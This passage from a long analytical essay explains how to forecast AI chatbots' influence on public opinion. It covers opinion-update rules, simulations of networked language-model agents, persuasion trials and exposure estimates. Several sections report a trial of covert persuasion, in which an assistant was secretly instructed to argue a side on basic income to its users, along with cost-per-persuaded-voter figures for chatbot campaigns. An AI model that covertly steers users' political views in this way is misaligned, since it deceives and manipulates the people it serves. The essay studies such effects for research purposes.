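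The same slowness makes the ten-year forecast hard to support. A forecaster can explain any null result by assuming that people change more slowly, so no feasible experiment could contradict the forecast, and the lack of a contradiction isn't evidence for it. A positive result after seven weeks doesn't support it much either, because the effect could keep growing, level off or fade.

A longer experiment would help more than a larger one. Detecting the 0.006 effect after three months would take about 260,000 participants. With the original 23,377, the effect would become detectable after about ten and a half months, if nobody dropped out. But during a longer experiment, platforms can change their algorithms without telling researchers, and people whose feeds are changed may get the same content elsewhere. After ten years, the system the forecast was about may no longer exist.

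Forecasters can make their predictions testable by stating how fast an effect will grow as well as how large it will become. For example, a one-year experiment among new users could contradict a forecast that feeds will raise hostility by 0.5 standard deviations in ten years and by at least 0.05 in the first year.

### What carries over to chatbots

The asymmetry on X suggests that taking a chatbot away from regular users may not reveal how much it influenced them. If using it has already changed whom they trust or where they look for information, their opinions may stay the same after it is gone. Researchers would learn more by giving a chatbot to people who haven't used one, then withdrawing it from a random half of them. Chatbots have no obvious equivalent of followed accounts, though stored memories of past conversations or a habit of asking the same system might have a similar effect.

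The results for feeds also suggest that forecasts should be about particular systems. X's algorithm promoted conservative activists in 2023, and its effects could change with its owner's preferences. A forecaster can't assume a chatbot would shift beliefs in the same direction without measuring which way the chatbot leans.

The effect sizes from feeds don't carry over to chatbots either, because a chatbot can answer a user's own objections, while a feed selects from posts that other people wrote. In the persuasion trials, a single conversation changed attitudes more than X's algorithm did in seven weeks, but people rarely have such conversations outside a study.

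The method of Carroll and colleagues could help companies compare chatbots before release, but it would need changes. It estimates a user's preferences using the options they turned down, which a recommender records, but in most chats the user sees only one answer. The method also needs a safe baseline, and a chatbot that answered at random would not be a useful one. An earlier version of the same chatbot could serve as the baseline, but it would have its own bias, and a new model with the same bias would look safe.

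## Replacing the update rule with simulated people

Most of the formulas covered so far reduce an opinion to a number and leave out what people say to each other. Some researchers want to replace the formulas with language models that play people, and watch how the simulated opinions change. *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion* (Reji, 2026) argues that one number and a fixed rule can't capture how people respond to news, arguments and their own mixed beliefs. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the more practical argument that data tracking real people's opinions over time are scarce, while simulated people can produce as much as a researcher wants.

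Before we use simulated people in a forecast about the public, we need to know that they change their opinions as people do, and only comparisons with human data can show that. Even if they followed the DeGroot rule perfectly, that would be a fact about language models.

### One simulation, step by step

In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) connected 20 agents in a network. Each agent was a copy of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with its own instructions.

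1. **Persona.** In the main experiments, the instructions told "self-confident" agents to give their own previous opinion a weight of 80% and "open-minded" agents to give it 60%. The rest was for their neighbours, in equal shares.
2. **Starting opinion.** Each agent began for, neutral or against on a topic such as Bitcoin, veganism or remote work.
3. **Exchange.** In each of 80 rounds, every agent received its own last message and its neighbours' messages, then wrote a new one.
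4. **Scoring.** A separate model, GPT-5-nano, rated each message from −3 (against) to 3 (for), and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

Some simulations still use a formula to update agents' opinions. Reji's agents write posts about immigration, but hand-written equations then change their attitudes. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026), an agent accepts, rejects or ignores an argument, and a rejection moves it one step away from the other agent's opinion. This rule builds in repulsion, which the experiments on people rarely found.

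### Whether the formulas describe language models

Because Yazici and colleagues put the weights in the instructions, the DeGroot rule gives an exact prediction of where each group should end up. The agents usually reached a consensus, but not the predicted one. The typical error was 0.32 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the rule predicted the right final category (for, neutral or against) 32% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Final opinions depended little on the starting ones. Groups that began mostly in favour of Bitcoin could turn against it, while groups discussing veganism drifted toward approval.

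The speed of convergence fitted much better. Under the DeGroot rule, disagreement eventually shrinks by about the same factor every round. That factor is |λ₂|, the size of the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights, and it is usually smaller in a well-connected network. The time for disagreement to halve is

ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|)

or 3.1 rounds if |λ₂| is 0.8 and 6.6 rounds if it is 0.9. The agents' halving times closely matched this formula. A forecaster could therefore predict how soon these agents would agree, but not what they would agree on.

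Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, looked for the missing ingredient. They had 30 agents discuss climate change, vaccines or gun control, and added a pull toward the language model's own leaning to the Friedkin-Johnsen rule:

xᵢ(t+1) = cb + gxᵢ(0) + (1 − c − g)[wᵢ₁x₁(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)]

Here b is the opinion the model leans toward on that topic, c is the weight of that leaning, and g is stubbornness, as before. Adding this leaning reduced the error in predicting average opinion by up to 88% on discussions not used for fitting. In the fullest model, which also let agents favour like-minded neighbours, c ranged from 0.17 to 0.37, while g never exceeded 0.04.

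For Llama 3.1 on gun control, they estimated a c of 0.289, a g of 0.038 and a b of 0.85, on a scale from −1 to 1. If every agent starts at the same opinion x(0), the group settles at

(cb + gx(0)) / (c + g)

which is 0.63 if they all start at −1 and 0.87 if they all start at 1. Two populations that begin at opposite ends of the scale finish less than a quarter of a point apart. In the panel surveys, by contrast, adults mostly drifted back to their own usual answers. Probine and colleagues caution that the b term may also absorb effects of the prompts and of the way they scored messages.

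Chuang, Goyal and others had reported a similar result in 2024. Their simulated people moved toward accurate information whatever persona they played. According to *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026), those agents split into camps only when prompted to show confirmation bias.

#### Small groups and invented topics

Classical update rules fit some small groups of agents well. He et al. had five agents spend 20 rounds discussing "What kind of person is Noah?", a topic invented so that the models would have no view on it. DeepSeek V3 agents followed the DeGroot rule almost exactly, with a total error of 0.009, while Mistral Large agents had an error of 1.10. The Friedkin-Johnsen rule also fit most of the models, with an average stubbornness between 0.02 and 0.18.

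These are fits to existing data. A DeGroot table for five agents has 20 free weights, and He and colleagues estimated them from the same discussion they were trying to explain. Once the agents agree, any set of weights predicts no further change, so later rounds hardly test the rule. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* found that the Friedkin-Johnsen pattern holds only for model families whose anchor is the starting opinion. In the other families, opinions moved outside the range of the group's starting opinions, which the Friedkin-Johnsen rule can't produce.

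The choice of language model can also reverse the outcome. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025), agents answered a yes-or-no question, learned what share of their peers disagreed, and answered again. Their answers changed little when that share was low, then switched sharply at a threshold. The threshold was above 70% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and below 50% for GPT-4o-mini. If 60% of its peers disagreed, a Gemini agent would usually keep its answer, while a GPT-4o-mini agent would usually change it.

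*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Akbar, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) isolated one source of such differences. Each agent's belief was a number stored outside the language model and updated with a fixed formula. The model only turned beliefs into messages and other agents' messages into numbers. When agents had almost no stubbornness and their starting beliefs averaged 0.50, groups converged at 0.50 with GPT-5.4, 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout. The update rule was identical, so small distortions in writing and reading messages must have accumulated, like the imaginary writing assistant's edits under DeGroot averaging.

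### Whether language models describe people

*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) built a benchmark from discussions among 2,788 Americans in groups of four. Each group discussed one of 107 topics, such as whether euthanasia can be justified. Participants privately rated a statement from 1 to 6, exchanged posts and chats with each of the other three in turn, and rated the statement again. The researchers then gave a language model each person's demographics, first rating, reasons and first post, and let the four simulated people continue the discussion by themselves.

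The table shows how much the spread of opinions within a group changed on average, measured by the standard deviation.

| | Private ratings | Public posts |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.34 | −0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on human discussions | −0.06 | −0.11 |

In private, the untrained model's agents converged more than three times as much as people did. The gap in public posts is weak evidence by itself, since the first two figures have standard errors of 0.17 and 0.14. Like people, the agents moved toward their partners, but they moved too far. For example, one participant who distrusted the mainstream news still called it "very biased" in the last round, while the simulated version of that participant said it had changed its mind and finished at the opposite end of the scale.

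Agents also agree more than people do when there is a right answer. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) replayed the discussions of 100 human groups working on the Wason task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each agent started from one participant's answer. In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, 51.1% of the human groups ended unanimous, compared with 85.2% of the simulated groups using a DeepSeek model in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode.

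Unanimous agreement did not show that a group was right. When Shao replaced the puzzle's well-known cards with neutral words, 74.0% of the reasoning-mode groups agreed on a wrong answer. Unanimity also didn't always require discussion. With the original cards, 91% of reasoning-mode groups were unanimous even when the agents couldn't see each other's messages, presumably because copies of one model reason alike.

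#### A real deliberation

In 2017, a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among those who took a side, support for resuming was 59.3% before a three-day session and 59.2% after it, so a forecast of no change would have been wrong by 0.1 percentage points. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) built 498 agents from real survey records matched to the panel and simulated the discussion with six language models. Simulated support moved by as much as 18 percentage points, and all six simulations ended with a majority for halting construction.

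Individual changes could have cancelled out in the panel's stable total, and the simulated session lacked the experts and moderators of the real one. But Jang and colleagues also ran a version in which agents never saw each other's messages. Its final results were within 9 points of the discussions' results for every model, which means much of the apparent persuasion didn't depend on discussion.

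The agents' starting opinions were also wrong. Before they read or discussed anything, their support for resuming ranged from 29% to 89% depending on the model, compared with 57% in the real panel. When the researchers gave each agent the actual first answer of the respondent it simulated, the final results came closer to the panel's. This was mostly because the agents kept the side they had been given, so the improvement doesn't explain how panel members responded to arguments.

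#### One argument at a time

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested single responses, using 3,016 pairs of replies from Reddit's r/ChangeMyView. In each pair, the original poster had credited one reply with changing their view. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply separately. The models were right 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

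Part of that poor score is unavoidable, because the models knew nothing about the posters beyond their posts, and some replies may have persuaded people who never said so. The effect of how the instructions were worded is harder to excuse. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies when told to play the poster, but about 20% when told to predict the poster's reaction as an observer. A forecaster could therefore make a simulated public easier or harder to persuade by rewriting one instruction.

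### When AI plays both the persuader and the audience

Using this method to forecast AI influence is circular, because the simulated public and the simulated chatbot may share training data and leanings. Suppose a simulated public starts at 0.5 on rent caps, has no stubbornness, and gives a weight of 20% to its language model's leaning of 0.8. It drifts to 0.80 without any chatbot. It also ends at 0.80 if the forecaster adds a chatbot that sits at 0.8, so a forecaster who compares only the start with the end would wrongly attribute the rise to the chatbot.

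Now put the chatbot at 0.2 and give it a weight of 5%. The public ends at

(0.20 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2) / 0.25 = 0.68

People seem to have moved away from the chatbot, from 0.50 to 0.68, although it actually held them back from 0.80.

Running the same simulation without the chatbot reveals this drift, and *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) includes such a baseline. Adding 80 AI agents that opposed the majority lowered support for capitalism from 89.4% to 58.8%, but support for feminism only from 79.5% to 75.5%. But a baseline can't show whether real people would find the same arguments convincing, or whether the difference between topics comes from the public or from the model.

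*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt simulated audiences. The researchers first recorded people's beliefs after each message from a GPT-5 persuader. About half barely changed their beliefs, while the rest shifted a lot early on and then drifted partway back. The researchers then had language models play the audience and added a "naive" persuader that just repeated that the claim was true or false. Ordinary simulated audiences changed their beliefs more in response to the naive persuader than to GPT-5. On internet censorship, one simulated person's belief rose from 0.03 to 0.92 after repetition but stayed at 0.03 after GPT-5's arguments.

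A simulated audience can also rank persuaders incorrectly. Among six persuaders, the naive one ranked second with an ordinary simulated audience, but last when Moore and colleagues gave the audience an explicit network of related beliefs and updated those beliefs with a probabilistic rule.

Using different companies' models for the two roles may not solve the problem, because Chen and colleagues found that models agreed with each other considerably more than with people. The bias can also work against the persuader. In the reactor study, agents were less likely to switch sides when an argument carried another participant's name than when it had no source, and 81% to 93% switched when the same argument appeared to be their own earlier statement. The same problems could affect the lock-in simulation by Qiu and colleagues, in which one small model played both the public and its trusted authority.

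The evidence for circularity is still indirect. Researchers could measure circularity by showing the same AI-written arguments to people and to simulated audiences. If a model persuades an audience simulated by its own model family more than its results with people would suggest, the excess is an estimate of the bias.

### What simulated people can contribute

Simulations let researchers vary the network, the topic or the wording across many experiments, then test the most interesting results on people. Yazici and colleagues collected more than 1.2 million messages from 764 experiments, which would be impractical with human participants. Simulations are also directly relevant to real platforms where AI agents talk to each other.

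Models built from simulated people can include mechanisms that a formula misses, such as a summary that omits an objection or an edit that softens a claim. Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated discussions to bring out arguments on a contested question, since their agents nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave. The researchers had no data to check whether real citizens would raise these arguments.

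Training the language models on human discussions is the most promising fix. In the DEBATE tests, it brought three models closer to human groups, including on topics absent from the training data, though they still made errors in how individuals' opinions changed. *Belief Engine* (2026) instead makes the update rule explicit again and uses the language model only to handle the words. In a replay of the DEBATE discussions, it was best at reconstructing the opinion changes that matched the evidence it had extracted from the messages, which is a narrower task than predicting all changes.

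In Moore and colleagues' study, a language model rated the human-likeness of the simulated audience with explicit beliefs at 81 out of 100, compared with 80 for real people and 65 for an ordinary simulated audience. But when the researchers checked both simulations against the beliefs of real people who had started from similar positions, the average errors were 0.143 and 0.145, too small a difference to favour either.

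The DEBATE sessions lasted 25 to 30 minutes, so the data don't measure how much of a change in belief remains a month later. Even a model that reproduced the discussions perfectly would need a retention rate from another source to simulate ten years.

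## Building a forecast from measured quantities

Trials and surveys now give rough values for several quantities that earlier forecasters had to assume. A forecaster can combine them in the order below. The example uses made-up numbers and measures support for rent caps on a scale from 0 to 100.

1. State the population, the opinion, the measure and the date. Here they are the adults of one country, support for rent caps, the average answer to one survey question, and a survey a year from now.
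2. Write down the no-change forecast first. The last survey average was 50, so the forecast is 50.
3. Take the effect of a single exposure from randomised trials. One conversation with a chatbot that favours caps raises a person's support by 8 points.
4. Multiply by the share of people who will really have such a conversation before the date. At 10%, the public's average rises by 0.8 points.
5. Multiply by the retention. At 40%, the rise is 0.32 points.
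6. Subtract the effect of AI systems and other sources that push the other way. The example has none.
7. Add the spread of the change from these people to the people they know.
8. Run the result under at least three update rules.
9. Report the whole range and the assumption that changes it most.

The baseline can include an existing trend. If support has been rising by half a point a year since before chatbots, the forecast without AI is 50.5, and any AI effect is added to that.

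The retention rate has to match the time between the conversations and the survey. Trials of persuasive chatbots have found that around 40% of the effect remains after a month. For conversations five to ten months before the survey, the 14% that Hackenburg and colleagues measured would be a better choice, and the predicted rise would be only 0.11 points.

The same calculation applies to opposing sources. If 4% of people talk with a chatbot that argues equally well against caps, support falls by 0.13 points, leaving a net rise of 0.19 points. AI can also replace other persuasion. If a woman asks a chatbot about rent caps instead of reading an editorial that would have moved her by 3 points, the chatbot's 8-point effect is a net gain of only 5 points.

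### Matching the effect to the exposure

The eight-week trial of covert persuasion provides a check on steps 3 and 4, because Velez and colleagues measured both quantities and the final result in the same population. One open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. The covert instruction raised the share of people who heard the assistant argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. Multiplying the two gives a forecast of 0.18 standard deviations, but the measured effect was 0.034. Even with a retention of one half, the forecast would be almost three times the measured effect.

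Multiplying the two numbers doesn't work here because they describe different events. The effect comes from a conversation devoted to basic income, while the exposure figure includes passing mentions of it. A forecaster has to multiply the effect of a full conversation by the share of people who have one, or the effect of a passing mention by the share who hear one.

The same mistake can happen with other kinds of persuasion data. *Blameocracy* (2025) estimates how political rhetoric that blames opponents affects donations, and converts the result to a persuasion rate, the share of people reached who donate because of the message. If the rhetoric reached everyone who could have encountered it, the rate is 0.94%. If it reached only a tenth of them, the same donations imply a rate of about 9.45%. A forecaster who applied the higher rate to the wider audience would predict ten times too many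 donations.

### How many people discuss politics with AI

Survey estimates of chatbot use vary widely depending on the question. About a quarter of US adults told Pew Research Center in February 2026 that they used chatbots daily, and another quarter used them less often. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a poll of 1,000 US adults, about 56% said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so up to 44% sometimes did. But in a poll of 1,892 registered voters described in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), only 15% said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. In the same poll, 62% planned to use Google Search, where people can read AI-written summaries without opening a chatbot.

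In the Reuters Institute's *How people are using AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of survey respondents worldwide had used a chatbot for news in the past week, up from 7% a year earlier. But Press Gazette (2026) reports no increase in the UK or the US.

Conversation records show people's actual behavior rather than their self-reports. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) found political content in 3.9% of 4.30 million public conversations from 2023 to 2025. Most of it was practical, such as requests for information or help with a document. The users had agreed to share their conversations or had published them, so they may not resemble other users.

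Two analyses of Claude show how much the definition matters:

- Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) counted conversations that touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and found that they made up 5.75% of US conversations in one week.
- *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026) used Anthropic's data for April and May, which sort conversations by their main topic, and put politics at about 0.5%. Only 3% of those conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

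The date of a measurement matters about as much. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that in late September, about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and that on Election Day in November the share was more than 5%. A forecaster who used the September figure for Election Day would have underestimated the share by a factor of about ten.

A share of conversations also has to become a share of people. In the covert persuasion trial, the assistant mentioned basic income in 3.4% of conversations, and people in that group had about 65 conversations each. If chance alone decided who heard a mention, the share who heard at least one would be

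1 − (1 − 0.034)⁶⁵ = 0.89

The actual share was 60%, because some people repeatedly gave the assistant openings and others never did. If people have 65 conversations each and 0.51% of those conversations are about elections, the same formula implies that at most about 28% of people would ever discuss an election.

The share of people to whom an AI has argued for one side, as it did in the trials, must be smaller than these figures, since most political conversations are requests for information. The 10% in the worked example is therefore probably too high for most single issues today.

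### Scaling trials to real campaigns

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) is the most complete attempt to convert effects measured in trials into votes. In two experiments with about 10,400 people, a chatbot was roughly as persuasive as a video of a human advocate or a real campaign advertisement. In the first experiment, both the chatbot and the video raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points, or 38% of the effect, remained five weeks later. On a three-question scale in the same experiment, 57% of the chatbot's effect remained, so a forecaster needs to know how much of the effect lasts on the measure named in step 1.

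Chen and colleagues then paid to measure the cost of exposure. They divided the price of each conversation by the lasting effect of 5 percentage points to get a cost per persuaded voter.

| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook-style ads inviting people to chat | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
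| Paid participants on Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| YouTube ads that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

The chatbot looks cheaper than ads only because the researchers discounted the two effects differently. They asked 12 experts what share of an ad's experimental effect would remain in a real campaign. The median answer was 14%, and answers ranged from 1% to 60%. The researchers applied the 1% figure to the ads and no discount to the chatbot, and they acknowledge both choices. With the median applied to both, an ad costs about $7 per persuaded voter and the chatbot about $340 to $530. The chatbot may deserve a smaller discount, since people who answer an ad inviting them to chat have chosen to talk, but no field result yet shows how large it should be.

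Getting more people to talk to the chatbot was also hard. Of 8,253 people who saw the ad with the reward, 73 wrote at least two messages. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the same ad to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, or 0.04% of the people reached. Their models were older than the ones that later outperformed debaters, but a model three times as persuasive would still gain votes from only 0.13% of the people reached.

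### Spread between people

Suppose that when a woman's opinion shifts, the opinions of everyone she knows shift by a share s of that amount in total. Those people pass on a share s of their own shifts, and so on:

total rise = 0.32 × (1 + s + s² + …) = 0.32 / (1 − s)

The total is 0.32 points if s is 0, 0.64 if s is 0.5 and 1.6 if s is 0.8. Because s is the sum of the effects on all her contacts, it can be large even if each of them barely moves. For example, s is 0.5 if she has ten friends who each move by 5% of her shift.

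Most experiments on spread measure what people do rather than what they think. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020), a review, describes a 2010 experiment in which Facebook showed 98% of users a message about voting with pictures of friends who said they had voted. The message increased turnout among people who saw it, while a version without the friends didn't, which suggests friends matter. An early estimate of how far the effect spread to users' friends was flawed because nearly all of those friends had seen the message too, and the estimate didn't properly separate spread from the message's direct effect on them. A later experiment corrected the analysis, and other researchers have looked for spread from petition signers to their followers and from lawn signs to nearby precincts.

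There is less evidence on attitudes. *Mitigating the Backfire Effect Using Pacing and Leading* (2020) used Twitter bots to try to change attitudes. Only 18 users retweeted the bots, and including the 213 users who could have been affected by those retweets made no appreciable difference to the results. This suggests that retweets did not distort the experiment, but it provides little evidence about conversations between friends.

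The formula also assumes that s stays the same however many people the AI reaches, which may not be true. *Higher-order Spillover Effects Under Partial Interference* (2026) found that, in a trial of a maternal and child health programme, the effect on friends of friends was strongest when few of a person's direct contacts were in the programme, and declined as more joined. The suggested explanation is that people learn from distant contacts mainly when their close contacts have nothing to tell them. If a popular chatbot gives everyone the same argument, a friend who repeats it may add little, in which case a constant s would overestimate the spread.

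None of these experiments measured how much of an AI-induced change in opinion people pass on to others. A forecaster can justify including this spread, but has to treat s as an assumption and show the result for several values.

### Running three rules

Under the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, if everyone is equally influential and equally stubborn, s equals 1 minus stubbornness, so an s of 0.8 means a stubbornness of 0.2. The DeGroot rule has no stubbornness, so s is 1 and only the AI's position limits the rise. If the AI stays at 80 and the public starts at an average of 50, the public's average rises 30 points.

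Doubling the trial effect from 8 to 16 points would double the totals of 0.32, 0.64 and 1.6, but would leave the DeGroot result at 30. Measured effects of persuasive conversations range from about 2 to 14 points, a factor of seven, while replacing the forecast without spread (0.32) with the DeGroot equilibrium (30) changes the result by a factor of 94.

Those 30 points have no date, but the exposure figure can supply one. If 10% of people have the conversation each year, one round of AI influence lasts a year. Every rule then has to give a rise of 0.32 points in the first year, and the rules differ only in how much carries over into later years:

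| Update rule | After 1 year | After 10 | After 65 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fading, nothing carries over | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Friedkin-Johnsen, stubbornness 0.2 | 0.32 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| DeGroot, AI fixed at 80 | 0.32 | 3.1 | 15 | 30 |

(The Friedkin-Johnsen rule stops at 1.5 instead of 1.6 because the AI's pull weakens slightly as the public moves toward it.)

With these inputs, a ten-year forecast would put average support between 50.3 and 53.1, compared with 50 if nothing changed. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much of a shift carries over from one year to the next. Under the DeGroot rule, the public takes 65 years to move halfway to the AI's position, and by then the chatbot will be out of use and many of the people will have died.

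Over ten years, exposure can affect the result more than the rule does. If 1% of people have the conversation each year, the range is 0.03 to 0.32 points. If 40% do, the range is 1.3 to 10.6 points. A forecaster who can't narrow the exposure figure should report both it and the rule as assumptions that strongly affect the result.

### When a small average matters

A rise of 0.32 points could have consequences even if it is too small for ordinary polls to detect. If opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points, researchers would need about 138,000 people in each of two surveys to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

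A small shift in average attitudes could decide a close vote. In the trial by Velez and colleagues, average attitudes toward a basic income shifted by 12 points, and the share of people who supported it shifted by 21 percentage points. At that rate, a shift of 0.32 points would add about 0.6 percentage points of support, enough to reverse a referendum that would otherwise fail by 49.8% to 50.2%. The rate depends on how many people are near the middle of the scale, so it won't be the same for every issue.

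Averages also hide concentrated effects. The 0.32-point average reflects a lasting rise of 3.2 points among the 10% who had the conversation and no change among everyone else. If those people were all the voters in a city that held its own vote on rent caps, the city's average would rise by 3.2 points. Chatbot use is uneven in practice. In the poll of registered voters, 21% of those under 35 expected to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 8% of those over 65. Only 9% of undecided voters expected to, a lower share than among people who had chosen a party, which makes chatbots less useful for reaching the voters who decide close elections.

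A forecaster should also estimate exposure and effect separately for judicial races and ballot measures. Voters often know little about these contests and hear few other arguments about them, and Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask Claude for help with a decision in them than in prominent contests.

### Common errors

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Reporting a long-run equilibrium as a forecast for a date | The forecast names a year, but nothing in the model says how long a round lasts |
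| Presenting a fit as a prediction | The model's accuracy comes from the same data that set its parameters |
| Leaving out the baseline | The forecaster gives an error or a correlation, but not the error of predicting no change |
| Using only one rule | The sensitivity tests change the numbers in the formula but never the formula |
| Mismatching effect and exposure | The effect comes from a long paid conversation, and the exposure is the number of chatbot users |

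The fourth error is easy to miss because even a forecast with hundreds of simulations can contain it. For instance, the simulations in the forecast about AI editing vary stubbornness and the share of adopters, but they all use the Friedkin-Johnsen rule.

### The study that would narrow the range most

The covert persuasion trial is the closest thing so far to a direct test of a long-range forecast. But most participants had few persuasive conversations, and Velez and colleagues didn't survey the participants' friends. They also dropped another survey planned for four weeks after the trial ended, because the initial effect was so small. The trial therefore can't show whether repeated shifts add up, how long they last or whether they spread.

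A two-year trial could measure all three. Researchers would recruit circles of friends and randomly assign each circle to no persuasive conversations with an AI, a single one, or one every month for a year. They would randomly choose which side the AI argues, so that the trial doesn't push people in one direction overall. In the second year, the conversations would stop for a random half of the monthly group, and everyone would keep answering the same survey questions every three months. One member of each circle would only answer the surveys and never talk with the AI.

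To measure spread, a trial needs nearly everyone in a person's circle to talk with the AI. Suppose s is 0.5, split evenly among ten friends, and a conversation leaves a lasting shift of 3.2 points. If only one member of the circle talks with the AI, each friend moves by 0.16 points, and detecting that would take about 550,000 friends in each group. If all ten friends of one untreated person talk with the AI, that person moves by 1.6 points, and detecting that would take about 5,500 such people in each group. Adjusting for participants' earlier answers would reduce noise and lower both numbers. The trial should also include some circles with only one or two treated members, in case spread depends on how many people already know the argument.

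Recruitment would be the hardest part. Velez and colleagues enrolled 4,423 of the 4.97 million registered voters they invited, and they didn't ask anyone to bring friends. Participants and their friends would also have to agree to possible persuasion, and knowing about it may make them more resistant. Since researchers would schedule the conversations, they would need a separate group with ordinary chatbot access to measure how often such conversations happen naturally.

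The results would still change the forecast. If the shifts disappeared within a year of the last conversation and the untreated friends never changed their views, the ten-year rise in the rent-cap example would be close to 0.3 points. If the shifts lasted and whole circles of friends kept them, the DeGroot figure of 3.1 points would be the better estimate.
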